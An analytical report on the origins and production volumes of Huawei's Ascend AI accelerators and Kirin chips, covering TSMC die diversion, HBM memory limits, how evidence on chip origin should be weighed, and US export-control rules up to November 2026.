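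However, Patel and colleagues also disagree with the official about SMIC. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. That would be about 2.5 million dies, more than six times the number needed for 200,000 910Cs. Imported dies could explain the difference between the two totals, but the forecasts for SMIC would still conflict.

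Patel and colleagues probably assumed a yield above 20 per cent in their forecast. At 20 per cent, 2.5 million dies would take about 13,000 wafers a month. That would be a large share of SMIC's capacity for most of 2025, but they write that Ascends received a relatively low share. They also write in one place that 20,000 wafers a month could provide millions of Ascend dies per month. The claim would make sense per year, but 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, working or not.

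If the official meant all Ascends, the figure looks too low, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies and memory for well over 200,000 accelerators.

Epoch AI puts production in 2025 at 800,000, almost the same as Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. CSIS's earlier *Securing the AGI Laurel* also drew on SemiAnalysis data for its Chinese totals, but it projected Huawei's combined output for 2024 and 2025 at 1.9 million, about 45 per cent more than the 1.31 million that Patel and colleagues later estimated.

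### The tighter limit

By late 2025 Huawei probably had access to more processor dies than it could use, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put beside them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million.

Most of the foreign HBM arrived before the US control on it took full effect at the end of December 2024. According to CSIS, Bloomberg had reported the planned control in August, which gave Huawei months to buy. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung shipped seven million stacks in the month between the formal announcement and the compliance date. Even before the control took effect, purchases on Huawei's behalf probably needed a licence.

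A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI uses the same kind of arithmetic to estimate what was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of accelerators survived packaging, so Huawei had used

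(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks.

The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for

2,800,000 / 8 × 0.80 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

The remainder is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have had enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs. With 90 per cent, it would have had enough for 410,000.

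Some foreign HBM also reached China after the control took effect. Epoch AI infers the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors that allegedly diverted it, but calls the estimate highly speculative. In its model, Huawei used this memory in 2025, leaving enough of the older stock for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

China's requests in trade talks are separate evidence that memory was the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines.

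Chinese production of HBM started from a very low level. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They forecast that Huawei would make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025 without more foreign memory, but thought it could make more than five million with unlimited memory.

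The forecast treated slower memory as a poor substitute. Huawei has since designed one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, that probably uses memory closer to LPDDR, the kind common in phones and laptops. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out. Huawei sells it for the stage when an AI model processes the user's input, which depends less on bandwidth. The other version, the 950DT, has HBM and suits the stage when the model generates its answer. Both versions use the same processor dies.

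This choice made the number of accelerators China could produce depend less on its supply of HBM. An analyst who assumed every Ascend needed HBM would have taken the extra 950PRs as evidence of smuggling.

### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. The model assigns each group of accelerators a source of memory. The table also shows their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. Epoch AI gives the total, and the approximate split between the groups follows from the 950's rating of about half an H100.

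| Accelerator | Units | Assumed source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or diverted | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Diverted foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The accelerators with Chinese memory, in the first and third rows, total about a million, or roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Cs make up less than a third of the units but provide almost two fifths of the computing power, so Huawei will lose a disproportionate share of its output when the foreign memory runs out.

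Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of that, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Accelerators using only Chinese HBM would amount to about half of one per cent of Nvidia's total. These figures are based on rated performance, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower because its software is less mature.

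In this model, the supply of processor dies is unlikely to limit production. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 2.9 million working dies if a quarter were lost in packaging. At a yield of 38 per cent, SMIC would need 4,400 wafers a month to make them, a small part of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expected it to reach in 2026. Even at 10 per cent, it would need fewer than 17,000, though much of its capacity may not be equipped for N+3.

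The memory figures are much less certain. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a report of Huawei's planned shipments. For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut the estimated output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. If CXMT expanded much earlier in the year, Huawei could make several hundred thousand more 950DTs.

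The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This supports the total but not the division by memory source, and the division matters most for detecting evasion. The same total could come from more Chinese HBM and less diverted HBM.

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly, with CXMT's capacity reaching 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone, though that would be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output.

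### The Ascend 950 in use

The Ascend 950 is in commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that the cloud service would start on 30 September in China and 30 November abroad. On 1 December the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek published speeds from a two-hour period and released the code it uses to run the model.

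Shan and Patel had already tested a working 950PR. They measured how quickly each processor core could read from different parts of memory, and the cores fell into two groups that matched the two dies. Such tests can check a chip's layout without destroying it, but they do not identify the foundry.

None of this evidence shows how many accelerators Huawei has made. DeepSeek's speeds would look the same whether it had a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. But the United States restricts Nvidia's sales there.

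Reports of shortages are also ambiguous, because either low production or demand growing faster than high production could cause them. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the older accelerator had sold out, as one would expect if the foreign memory was running low. In September Huawei admitted that its supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026), relaying Reuters, adds that Huawei was limiting foreign sales because it could not meet demand at home.

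The origin of the memory is unclear for both versions of the Ascend 950. Epoch AI bases its view of the 950PR partly on a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. But Shan and Patel describe the memory in the 950PR they tested as HBM, and Huawei's monitoring software also labels it that way. The label may be carried over from earlier models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that CXMT could have made a custom hybrid. If the 950PR contains true HBM, though, Epoch AI's model lacks a source for the memory in half of Huawei's accelerators.

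DeepSeek's published speeds came from the 950DT, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026), so Huawei has obtained at least some fast memory for that chip. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its own came from.

That may still be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM would need about a million stacks before packaging losses, and a first run of that size might not count as volume production. The old stockpile is a less likely source, because most of its stacks are too small and too slow for the 950DT. The main candidates are therefore early Chinese production and diverted foreign memory, and a teardown of several 950DTs could help distinguish them.

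## How often were first readings wrong, and how should the evidence be weighed?

In each of the four best-known cases, at least one early account of the chip's origin was wrong. Some of these errors were false alarms, which treat permitted conduct as cheating. Others were missed violations, which treat cheating as permitted conduct, or wrong estimates of what China could manufacture. Judged by the US rules, the four cases compare as follows:

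| Product | Mistaken early reading | Later finding | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | The processor was old TSMC stock, or SMIC could make very few | SMIC made it on N+2, and Huawei went on to sell Kirin products in large numbers | Capacity estimated too low |
| Qingyun L540 laptop, December 2023 | SMIC had made a 5 nm chip in defiance of sanctions | TSMC had made the chip by August 2020 | False alarm; capacity estimated too high |
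| Ascend 910B, 2023–24 | SMIC made the dies | TSMC made many of them, apparently through Sophgo's order | Missed violation; capacity estimated too high |
| Ascend 910C, 2025 | SMIC made the dies, or TSMC made them under orders from before the ban | Several samples contained TSMC dies, apparently from the diverted supply | Missed violation; the SMIC reading also put capacity too high |

One of the competing early guesses about the Mate 60 Pro, that SMIC had made its processor, was correct, but doubts about how many SMIC could make lasted longer. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). If all of them shipped after the phone's launch, the average is about 32 million a year. The figure is Huawei's own and may include products with old TSMC chips,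 but it is hard to reconcile with SMIC being able to make only a token number.

### The laptop that looked like a breakthrough

Huawei launched the Qingyun L540 laptop in December 2023, and its brochures and website described the Kirin 9006C processor as a 5 nm chip. The Chinese outlet Kuai Technology was the first to report a breakthrough, according to an Asia Financial story reposted in climateerinvest's *Chips* (2023). Huawei described the chip accurately but did not say who had made it.

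Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* considered whether the laptop's chip came from old TSMC stock. The chip was similar in many ways to the TSMC-made Kirin 9000 and ran at a similar speed. But the article thought it made little sense to store expensive phone processors for three years and then put them in a cheap laptop. It leaned towards SMIC as the manufacturer, partly because an anonymous expert had told a trade publication that SMIC was preparing a 5 nm process using DUV machines.

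That argument would have been reasonable for a company with normal suppliers, but Huawei had been hoarding chips because it expected to lose its supplier. One reader commented under the article that the chips were probably TSMC leftovers, because Huawei already had a backlog of one to three months on the Mate 60 Pro's processor and was unlikely to be expanding production of a low-yield laptop chip. The graphics processor also suggested that the Kirin 9006C was an older chip. Arm had designed it, whereas Huawei had designed the one in the Mate 60 Pro's processor, so a new chip with Arm graphics would have been a step backwards.

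The Mate 60 Pro probably made people too quick to dismiss the stockpile explanation. Three months earlier, some had suspected that the phone's chip came from old TSMC stock, but SMIC had made it, as others suspected.

The mistake then became evidence for another claim. Tom's Hardware's *Evidence mounts that China has sanctions-defying 5nm tech* covered a report that SMIC would make Huawei's next AI chip on N+2, a process some people believed was 5 nm-class. The article cited the laptop as an earlier sign of the same technology.

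In January 2024 TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg. Its report, *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, attributed the processor to TSMC "with high confidence". The chip's process and wiring layers matched those of the Kirin 9000, and its package dated from week 35 of 2020, in late August. That was within the 120 days that the May 2020 rule gave foundries to ship chips already in production, so Huawei obtained the chip lawfully if TSMC had started making it by 15 May.

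SMIC's shares fell 2 per cent in Hong Kong, according to the Bloomberg story carried by AJOT. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei teardown shows 5-nm laptop chip made in Taiwan, not China* notes that neither Huawei nor TSMC commented, and that it remained unclear how Huawei had obtained a three-year-old processor. The teardown established which foundry made the chip and when. It is a strong inference that the chip came from Huawei's own stockpile, because TSMC was still supplying Huawei directly at that date.

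A similar rumour followed the launch of another Huawei laptop, the MateBook Fold, in May 2025. This time the processor was said to be made on SMIC's N+3, supposedly a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported in June that SMIC had made it on N+2, the same process as in the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights inferred that SMIC probably could not yet make a 5 nm equivalent at scale. Its measurement of the laptop chip still stands, but its own teardown of the Kirin 9030 six months later contradicted its description of N+3 as a 5 nm process.

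### Who thought SMIC made the Ascend 910B?

Before October 2024, most public accounts said SMIC made the 910B. The market research firm TrendForce said in 2023 that SMIC was "likely" making it on N+2, according to I-Connect007's *China Continues to Enhance AI Chip Self-Sufficiency*. Potkin and Zhu reported stronger evidence in February 2024 in *Exclusive-AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*. Three people told them that one facility made both Huawei's Ascend chips and its Kirin phone chips, and two of the three said low yield was limiting output. In June 2024, TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* cited a Korean report that SMIC had been mass-producing the 910B for more than half a year.

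These reports may all have been true, since SMIC seems to have made some 910B dies, but it was a mistake to assume that SMIC made all of them.

The most careful analysis made the same assumption. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the 910B with the original Ascend 910, using technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products. It found that Huawei's advertised performance gain of 80 trillion operations a second was actually about 60 trillion, because Huawei had changed what it counted. But CSET relied on press reports and other online sources to identify the foundry. Its main text describes the chip as made in mainland China, while a note says only that SMIC "is believed" to make it.

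CSET also noticed that the 910B had 20 to 25 active processing cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the 910, and took this as a sign of trouble at SMIC. Poor yields might have forced Huawei to switch off some cores on a 32-core die, or Huawei might have removed cores to make the die smaller and fit more on SMIC's scarce wafers. Die photographs supported neither explanation. They showed what appeared to be 25 cores on a die of 666 square millimetres, 46 per cent larger than the 910's main die.

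Tom's Hardware had those photographs and still suggested that the die was so large because SMIC's process was less dense than TSMC's. It thought the alternative, that Huawei had greatly enlarged the cores, was unlikely. TechInsights later identified the die as TSMC's, so SMIC's density could not explain its size. People had kept attributing the chip to SMIC because they could explain each of its odd features by some weakness at SMIC.

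The mistaken belief that SMIC made every 910B helped to hide the diversion of TSMC dies, because it gave people no reason to search TSMC's orders for the design. Few people thought the chip complied with US law, since SMIC also needed a licence to supply Huawei. But they missed the breach involving TSMC, which was easier to stop because TSMC could end it by suspending a single customer.

The error also inflated estimates of China's capacity. If a share *s* of the dies came from abroad, an analyst who credited SMIC with all of them would overstate its output by a factor of

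1 / (1 − s).

Counting every Ascend die as SMIC's would double the estimate of SMIC's output if half the dies came from TSMC, and multiply it by five if 80 per cent did. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascends in 2024. If all of these were 910Bs and 80 per cent had TSMC dies, SMIC would have supplied about 101,000. The true share is unknown, but Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

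The TSMC dies also don't prove that SMIC could make hardly any of its own. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) took the finding as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips. That was plausible, but Huawei would have had good reason to buy from TSMC even if SMIC could have met its needs, because TSMC's yields were better and each order left more of SMIC's capacity for phone chips.

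CSET found that the 910B first appeared in documents in October 2022, but thought Huawei was unlikely to have marketed it to outside customers before early 2023. This timing makes the House committee's account that Huawei obtained the TSMC dies in 2023 and 2024 more plausible.

### The same mistake with the Ascend 910C

In April 2025, a month after CSIS reported on Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, Fortune (2025) wrote that US rules forced Huawei to rely on Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC. That was the rules' purpose, but Huawei had already got round them. Lockwood's online notes, which include information from September 2026, still attribute the 910C's processor dies to SMIC, and that may be true of some units.

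TrendForce relayed another report that TSMC had made most of the 910C's dies under large orders that Huawei placed before the restrictions. The report named the right foundry but was probably wrong about how Huawei got the dies, so it described what was probably a violation as lawful stockpiling. Bloomberg reported that TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples, but Huawei could have obtained them either way.

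### A worked example of weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule shows why only some findings can settle a question. An analyst gives each explanation a starting probability and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true. The analyst then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose an unexplained advanced chip appears in a Huawei product, and an analyst starts with a 60 per cent probability that SMIC made it, 25 per cent that it is pre-ban stock and 15 per cent that it came through third-party diversion. The package turns out to have a date code from 2020. All the numbers here are invented to show the method:

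| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of a 2020 date code | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC manufacture | 60% | 1% | 0.006 | about 3% |
| Pre-ban stockpile | 25% | 90% | 0.225 | about 96% |
| Third-party diversion | 15% | 2% | 0.003 | about 1% |

The likelihood of a 2020 code is below 100 per cent for a stockpiled chip because Huawei could have stored bare dies and packaged them later. The other two likelihoods are low because a recently made chip would have a 2020 code only if someone had falsified or misread the code.

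The result depends little on the starting guesses. An analyst who began 90 per cent sure of SMIC, with 8 per cent for a stockpile and 2 per cent for diversion, would still reach about 88 per cent for the stockpile. Whether the date code is genuine matters more, because a company with diverted chips has a motive to backdate them. If a diverted chip had a 30 per cent chance of carrying a 2020 code, instead of 2 per cent, the original analyst's probability of diversion would be about 16 per cent. The laptop chip's process and wiring also matched a processor from 2020, which supported the date without relying on the code.

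Now suppose the analyst has no date code, but a teardown shows that TSMC made the die. This rules out SMIC. The starting probabilities of the other two explanations add up to 40 per cent, so after rescaling they become

stockpile: 25 / 40 = 62.5 per cent
diversion: 15 / 40 = 37.5 per cent.

Both explanations have become more likely, but the stockpile is still five thirds as likely as diversion. A TSMC die would be expected under either explanation, so finding one doesn't help to choose between them, and neither would more teardowns that only identify TSMC again.

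Order records can separate the two. Suppose TSMC finds that it has recently been making the same design for another customer. If the likelihood of such a record is 80 per cent under diversion and 2 per cent under a stockpile, the probability of diversion becomes

(0.375 × 0.80) / (0.375 × 0.80 + 0.625 × 0.02) = 96 per cent.

The reported match with Sophgo's order had roughly this effect in the case of the 910B.

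The method fails if an analyst starts by giving the true explanation a probability of zero, because no evidence can then raise it. When Tom's Hardware reported the TSMC finding, it wrote that Huawei could not possibly have sneaked such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary. Anyone who accepted that would have to conclude that the dies were old stock or that the teardown was wrong. After the news about Sophgo, Shilov acknowledged in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* that the newsroom had debated whether a proxy could work for such advanced processors, and accepted that one apparently had.

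Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a report naming SMIC is twice as likely to appear if SMIC made the chip as if it did not, three independent reports would raise a starting probability of 60 per cent to 92 per cent. If all three derive from one conjecture, they count as one report and raise it only to 75 per cent. It is unclear how far the reports about the 910B shared sources, but TrendForce's conjecture and a later article that repeats it should count as one.

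Finally, these explanations are mutually exclusive only for a single die. SMIC made some 910B dies and TSMC made others, so naming either company as the maker of the 910B was partly right.

### What biases the readings

Huawei said little about its chips, which left others to explain them. For six years after the Mate 40 in 2020, it did not introduce a new Kirin chip at a flagship launch, according to Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Potkin and Zhu described the company as "low-key" about its chipmaking. When Bloomberg asked about the TSMC die, Huawei replied that it had "never launched the 910B chip". That statement could be literally true, since Huawei had held no launch event, but Tom's Hardware reported it as a claim that the chip did not exist.

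Huawei's silence provides little evidence of whether the chips came from a diversion scheme or a Chinese factory. The company would have reason to hide a diversion scheme, but also to protect a Chinese factory's suppliers from new sanctions, so it would probably stay quiet in either case.

Huawei has since become more open, though mainly about what its chips can do. At the September 2026 launch it presented the Kirin 9050 Pro's layered design, and *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li, Ma and Chu, 2026) reported the company's claim of a 42 per cent improvement in phone performance, but neither the design nor the claim identifies the foundry.

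Chinese publicity favours the explanation that a chip was made in China rather than stockpiled, because domestic production is a national success. *Huawei 5nm's hard reality check*, by Gao and Li, reports that the state broadcaster CCTV claimed in 2025 that SMIC had achieved a breakthrough in 5 nm production. The MateBook Fold's processor did not support this claim. Such publicity can mislead both admirers of China's industry and American critics who want tougher sanctions.

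The interests of people in the export-control debate are harder to allow for, because the same finding can support opposite arguments. Those who want tighter controls can cite high Chinese output as a threat, or low output as proof that controls work. Patel and colleagues argue both that the controls have constrained China and that they are too weak to keep Huawei away from TSMC. These claims are compatible, but almost any new number could support one of them. Opponents of controls can cite high output to argue that sanctions are futile. American companies that want to sell chips to China also benefit from high estimates, since a ban achieves less if China can make its own.

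Claims from sources with an interest in the matter may still be true, but that interest is a reason to prefer evidence that others can check. TechInsights benefits commercially from attention, but its attributions have not consistently favoured one side. It has traced some of Huawei's surprising chips to SMIC and others to TSMC.

Officials have evidence that outsiders never see, so their statements could be better informed than any public analysis, but they choose what to release and often speak anonymously. Bloomberg reported that US officials repeatedly doubted that SMIC could make 7 nm chips at scale, but those officials also had an interest in showing that their controls worked. In mid-October 2024, BIS met TSMC to discuss, among other things, whether third-party distributors could give China access to restricted technology. One of Bloomberg's sources said the meeting did not cover the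 TechInsights report. Officials may therefore have had other reasons to worry about intermediaries, but the public cannot tell what they were.

Secret evidence is easier to trust when it leads to a prediction others can test. Officials told CSIS of two million TSMC dies, which implied that many 910Cs would contain them. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910Cs, which fits that prediction but does not confirm the number.

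### Why there is no error rate

A handful of famous cases can't show how often first readings were wrong, because analysts take apart products that surprise them and journalists remember the cases in which the first explanation proved wrong. Suppose observers correctly identified the foundry in 996 ordinary Chinese products and misidentified it in the four famous ones. The error rate would be 100 per cent among the famous cases but only 0.4 per cent overall. There could also be many undiscovered errors about products that nobody has taken apart.

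The count also depends on whose reading comes "first". Some observers correctly suspected that SMIC had made the Mate 60 Pro's chip, while others wrongly suspected old stock. The direction of later errors is also hard to summarise. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) described the processor in Huawei's Mate 70 phone as a sign that the company's chip advances were stalling. A TechInsights analyst cited in the article said the new chip would be slower and draw more power than a 2019 design on TSMC's 7 nm EUV process, but would outperform Huawei's chip from the previous year. SMIC's N+3 process appeared a year later, so whether "stalling" was an error depends on how long a pause the word implies.

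To measure an error rate, researchers would have to choose products before anyone knew which would be surprising, record each analyst's probabilities and then take every product apart.

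## What did governments do while the evidence was unclear?

The US government gradually shifted the burden of proof. In September 2023, officials wanted more information about the Mate 60 Pro's processor before they would call it a violation. Since 19 November 2026, foundries have had to presume that advanced chips from affected Chinese designers are controlled, and they need a US licence to supply those chips unless an exception applies. The discovery of TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators was probably the main cause of this change. China objects to the controls themselves, whatever the evidence in a particular case.

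### The phone chip

After TechInsights identified the maker of the phone's processor, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the United States would seek "more information" about it. On 19 September Raimondo said there was no evidence of production at scale. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted action at once. He and other Republicans wrote to the head of BIS that the reports "suggest a violation". They called for a full economic blockade of Huawei and SMIC and for criminal prosecution of the companies' executives, according to CSIS.

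Raimondo was talking about how many chips SMIC could make, which matters for judging whether the controls were working. McCaul was asking whether SMIC had broken the law, and delivering even a single chip to Huawei without a required licence would be a violation.

BIS issues the licences, so it would know whether SMIC had one. To prove a violation, it would also have needed evidence that the chip was made using machines or software covered by the 2020 rule. It very likely was, but the machines were in Shanghai, where American investigators could not inspect them.

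In late 2023 the Commerce Department suspended licences to supply SMIC South. Withdrawing permission for future sales takes less proof than a prosecution. Officials stayed cautious for much longer in how they described past deliveries. In May 2025 BIS still described a breach as only "likely", and it was referring to AI chips, not the phone's processor.

### A presumption for foundries

TSMC stopped supplying one customer, Sophgo, in October 2024. The next month the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips at 7 nm or below to China, Reuters reported. The order applied even to Chinese customers whom nobody had accused of helping Huawei.

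BIS followed with a general system in January 2025, when it also put Sophgo on the Entity List. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, set out the system. Whether a chip needs a licence depends partly on its performance and intended use, which the designer knows more about than the foundry does. BIS was concerned that some designers had misrepresented these details, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

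The rule required foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip, roughly one made at 16 nm or below, was a controlled data-centre chip until they had grounds to overcome that presumption. Previously, a foundry could treat a 7 nm phone processor, for example, as uncontrolled if the designer's description put it outside the limits.

A foundry could overcome the presumption that a chip was controlled if BIS had approved the chip's designer. A designer with a pending application could also hold a temporary "authorised" status for up to 180 days, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. For other designers, the foundry or a packaging company could check the chip and confirm that it fell outside the controls. Involving packagers makes sense because a foundry that ships bare dies does not know how many dies or how much memory the final product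 will contain. TSMC was probably in that position with Sophgo's dies.

The rule took effect on 16 January, before companies could comment on it, and BIS accepted comments until 14 March. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, was among those that responded (SIA, 2025).

### The penalty TSMC might face

When Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, the Commerce Department had taken no public action. Its first step is usually a "proposed charging letter", which sets out the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

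The department could accuse TSMC of supplying Huawei, but it might then have to show that TSMC knew, or should have known, where the dies were going. It could instead argue, as Heim does, that TSMC needed a licence to make such a chip for any Chinese company. That would probably be easier to prove, because TSMC had the chip's layout and knew that Sophgo was Chinese.

The $1 billion figure is based on the legal maximum, but actual penalties have varied widely. Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, or about 27 per cent of their value. If TSMC's sales to Sophgo were worth $500 million, a penalty in the same proportion would be about $136 million. Applied Materials later paid the maximum for its shipments to SMIC.

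Politics could also affect the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a "dramatic increase" in enforcement and fines. But TSMC had just announced that it would invest a further $100 billion in the United States, and the United States and Taiwan were about to renegotiate their trade relationship. Taiwan's economy minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, said that TSMC respected the law and that the ministry had received no notice of a fine. TSMC said it was cooperating.

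### The guidance on using Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS extended the presumption from companies that make chips to companies that use them. It issued two guidance documents and a policy statement, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. One of the documents warned companies about using advanced Chinese AI chips, including Ascend models.

BIS reasoned that such a chip had probably been designed with American software, made on machines that depend on American technology, or both, in which case supplying it to a company like Huawei would have required a US licence. General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations forbids people to deal in goods when they know that a violation has occurred. Because BIS had published its view that violations were likely, it could argue that anyone who later used an Ascend had been warned.

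This argument applies whether SMIC or TSMC made the die, so BIS did not need to know which Ascends contained diverted dies. BIS also never had to show that a particular chip was illegal. That made the guidance easy to apply to foreign companies that value their access to American technology. It probably had much less influence on buyers in China, where most Ascends go and where the government does not accept the US rules.

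The other documents also dealt with risk more than proof. BIS listed warning signs of diversion and said it might put companies on the Entity List over some dealings involving Chinese firms "even where no export violation occurs", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

### Did the foundry checks still apply?

In the same month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would formally rescind it later. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025, and it required a licence for certain advanced AI chips almost everywhere in the world. The announcement also weakened the effect of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, though it did not address that rule directly.

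The due-diligence rule determined how a foundry had to classify a chip, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for that class of chip worldwide. Without the worldwide requirement, a foundry could presume that a die was a controlled data-centre chip and still ship it without a licence to a designer in, for example, Malaysia. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China were still subject to a licence requirement, but a foundry that made no checks might not discover that a designer had a Chinese parent.

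In May 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, classed the BIS press release as a "rule" in its own right. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the non-enforcement policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule was still on the books, but BIS was not enforcing it, and BIS's authority to suspend it that way was in doubt.

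Politicians from both parties then pressed BIS over the foundry checks. On 17 July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, that the loophole "remains open today". Kessler had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be illegal. Warren demanded documents under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and noted that Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

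In August Moolenaar asked BIS to make clear that the due-diligence rule was still in effect, according to the House Select Committee on China. He also requested a briefing by the end of the month on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by foundries ignoring the rule (Moolenaar, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quoted his specific worry that TSMC might export unpackaged dies without checks to unapproved designers outside China. The article wrongly reported that the administration had announced it would not enforce the due-diligence rule itself.

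*BIS Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, argues that the rule never lapsed. This is compatible with the politicians' complaint, because a rule can be in force and still have little effect where no licence is required. Kessler's testimony did not remove the problem either. A sale to a front company is illegal whether or not the foundry investigates its customer, but the law can stop the sale only if someone discovers the front.

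Moolenaar cited Sophgo as the precedent, but Sophgo is a Chinese company and was always subject to the licence requirement, so the gap would have helped only a similar intermediary set up in another country. Warren's evidence that anyone had used the gap was a press report that it "may be allowing" high-end chips to reach Beijing. The case for closing the gap therefore depended on how easily someone could exploit it rather than on a documented diversion.

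### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed much of the gap. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. Classifying a die as a data-centre chip therefore affects exports to those five countries again.

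The rule also left foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, TSMC could previously check the computing power and other characteristics of some Chinese designs and clear those outside the controls. It can no longer do this for affected Chinese customers, even if its engineers are certain a chip is harmless.

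Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a licence. Affected customers can generally still order chips at 28 and 40 nm, but without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. BIS's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

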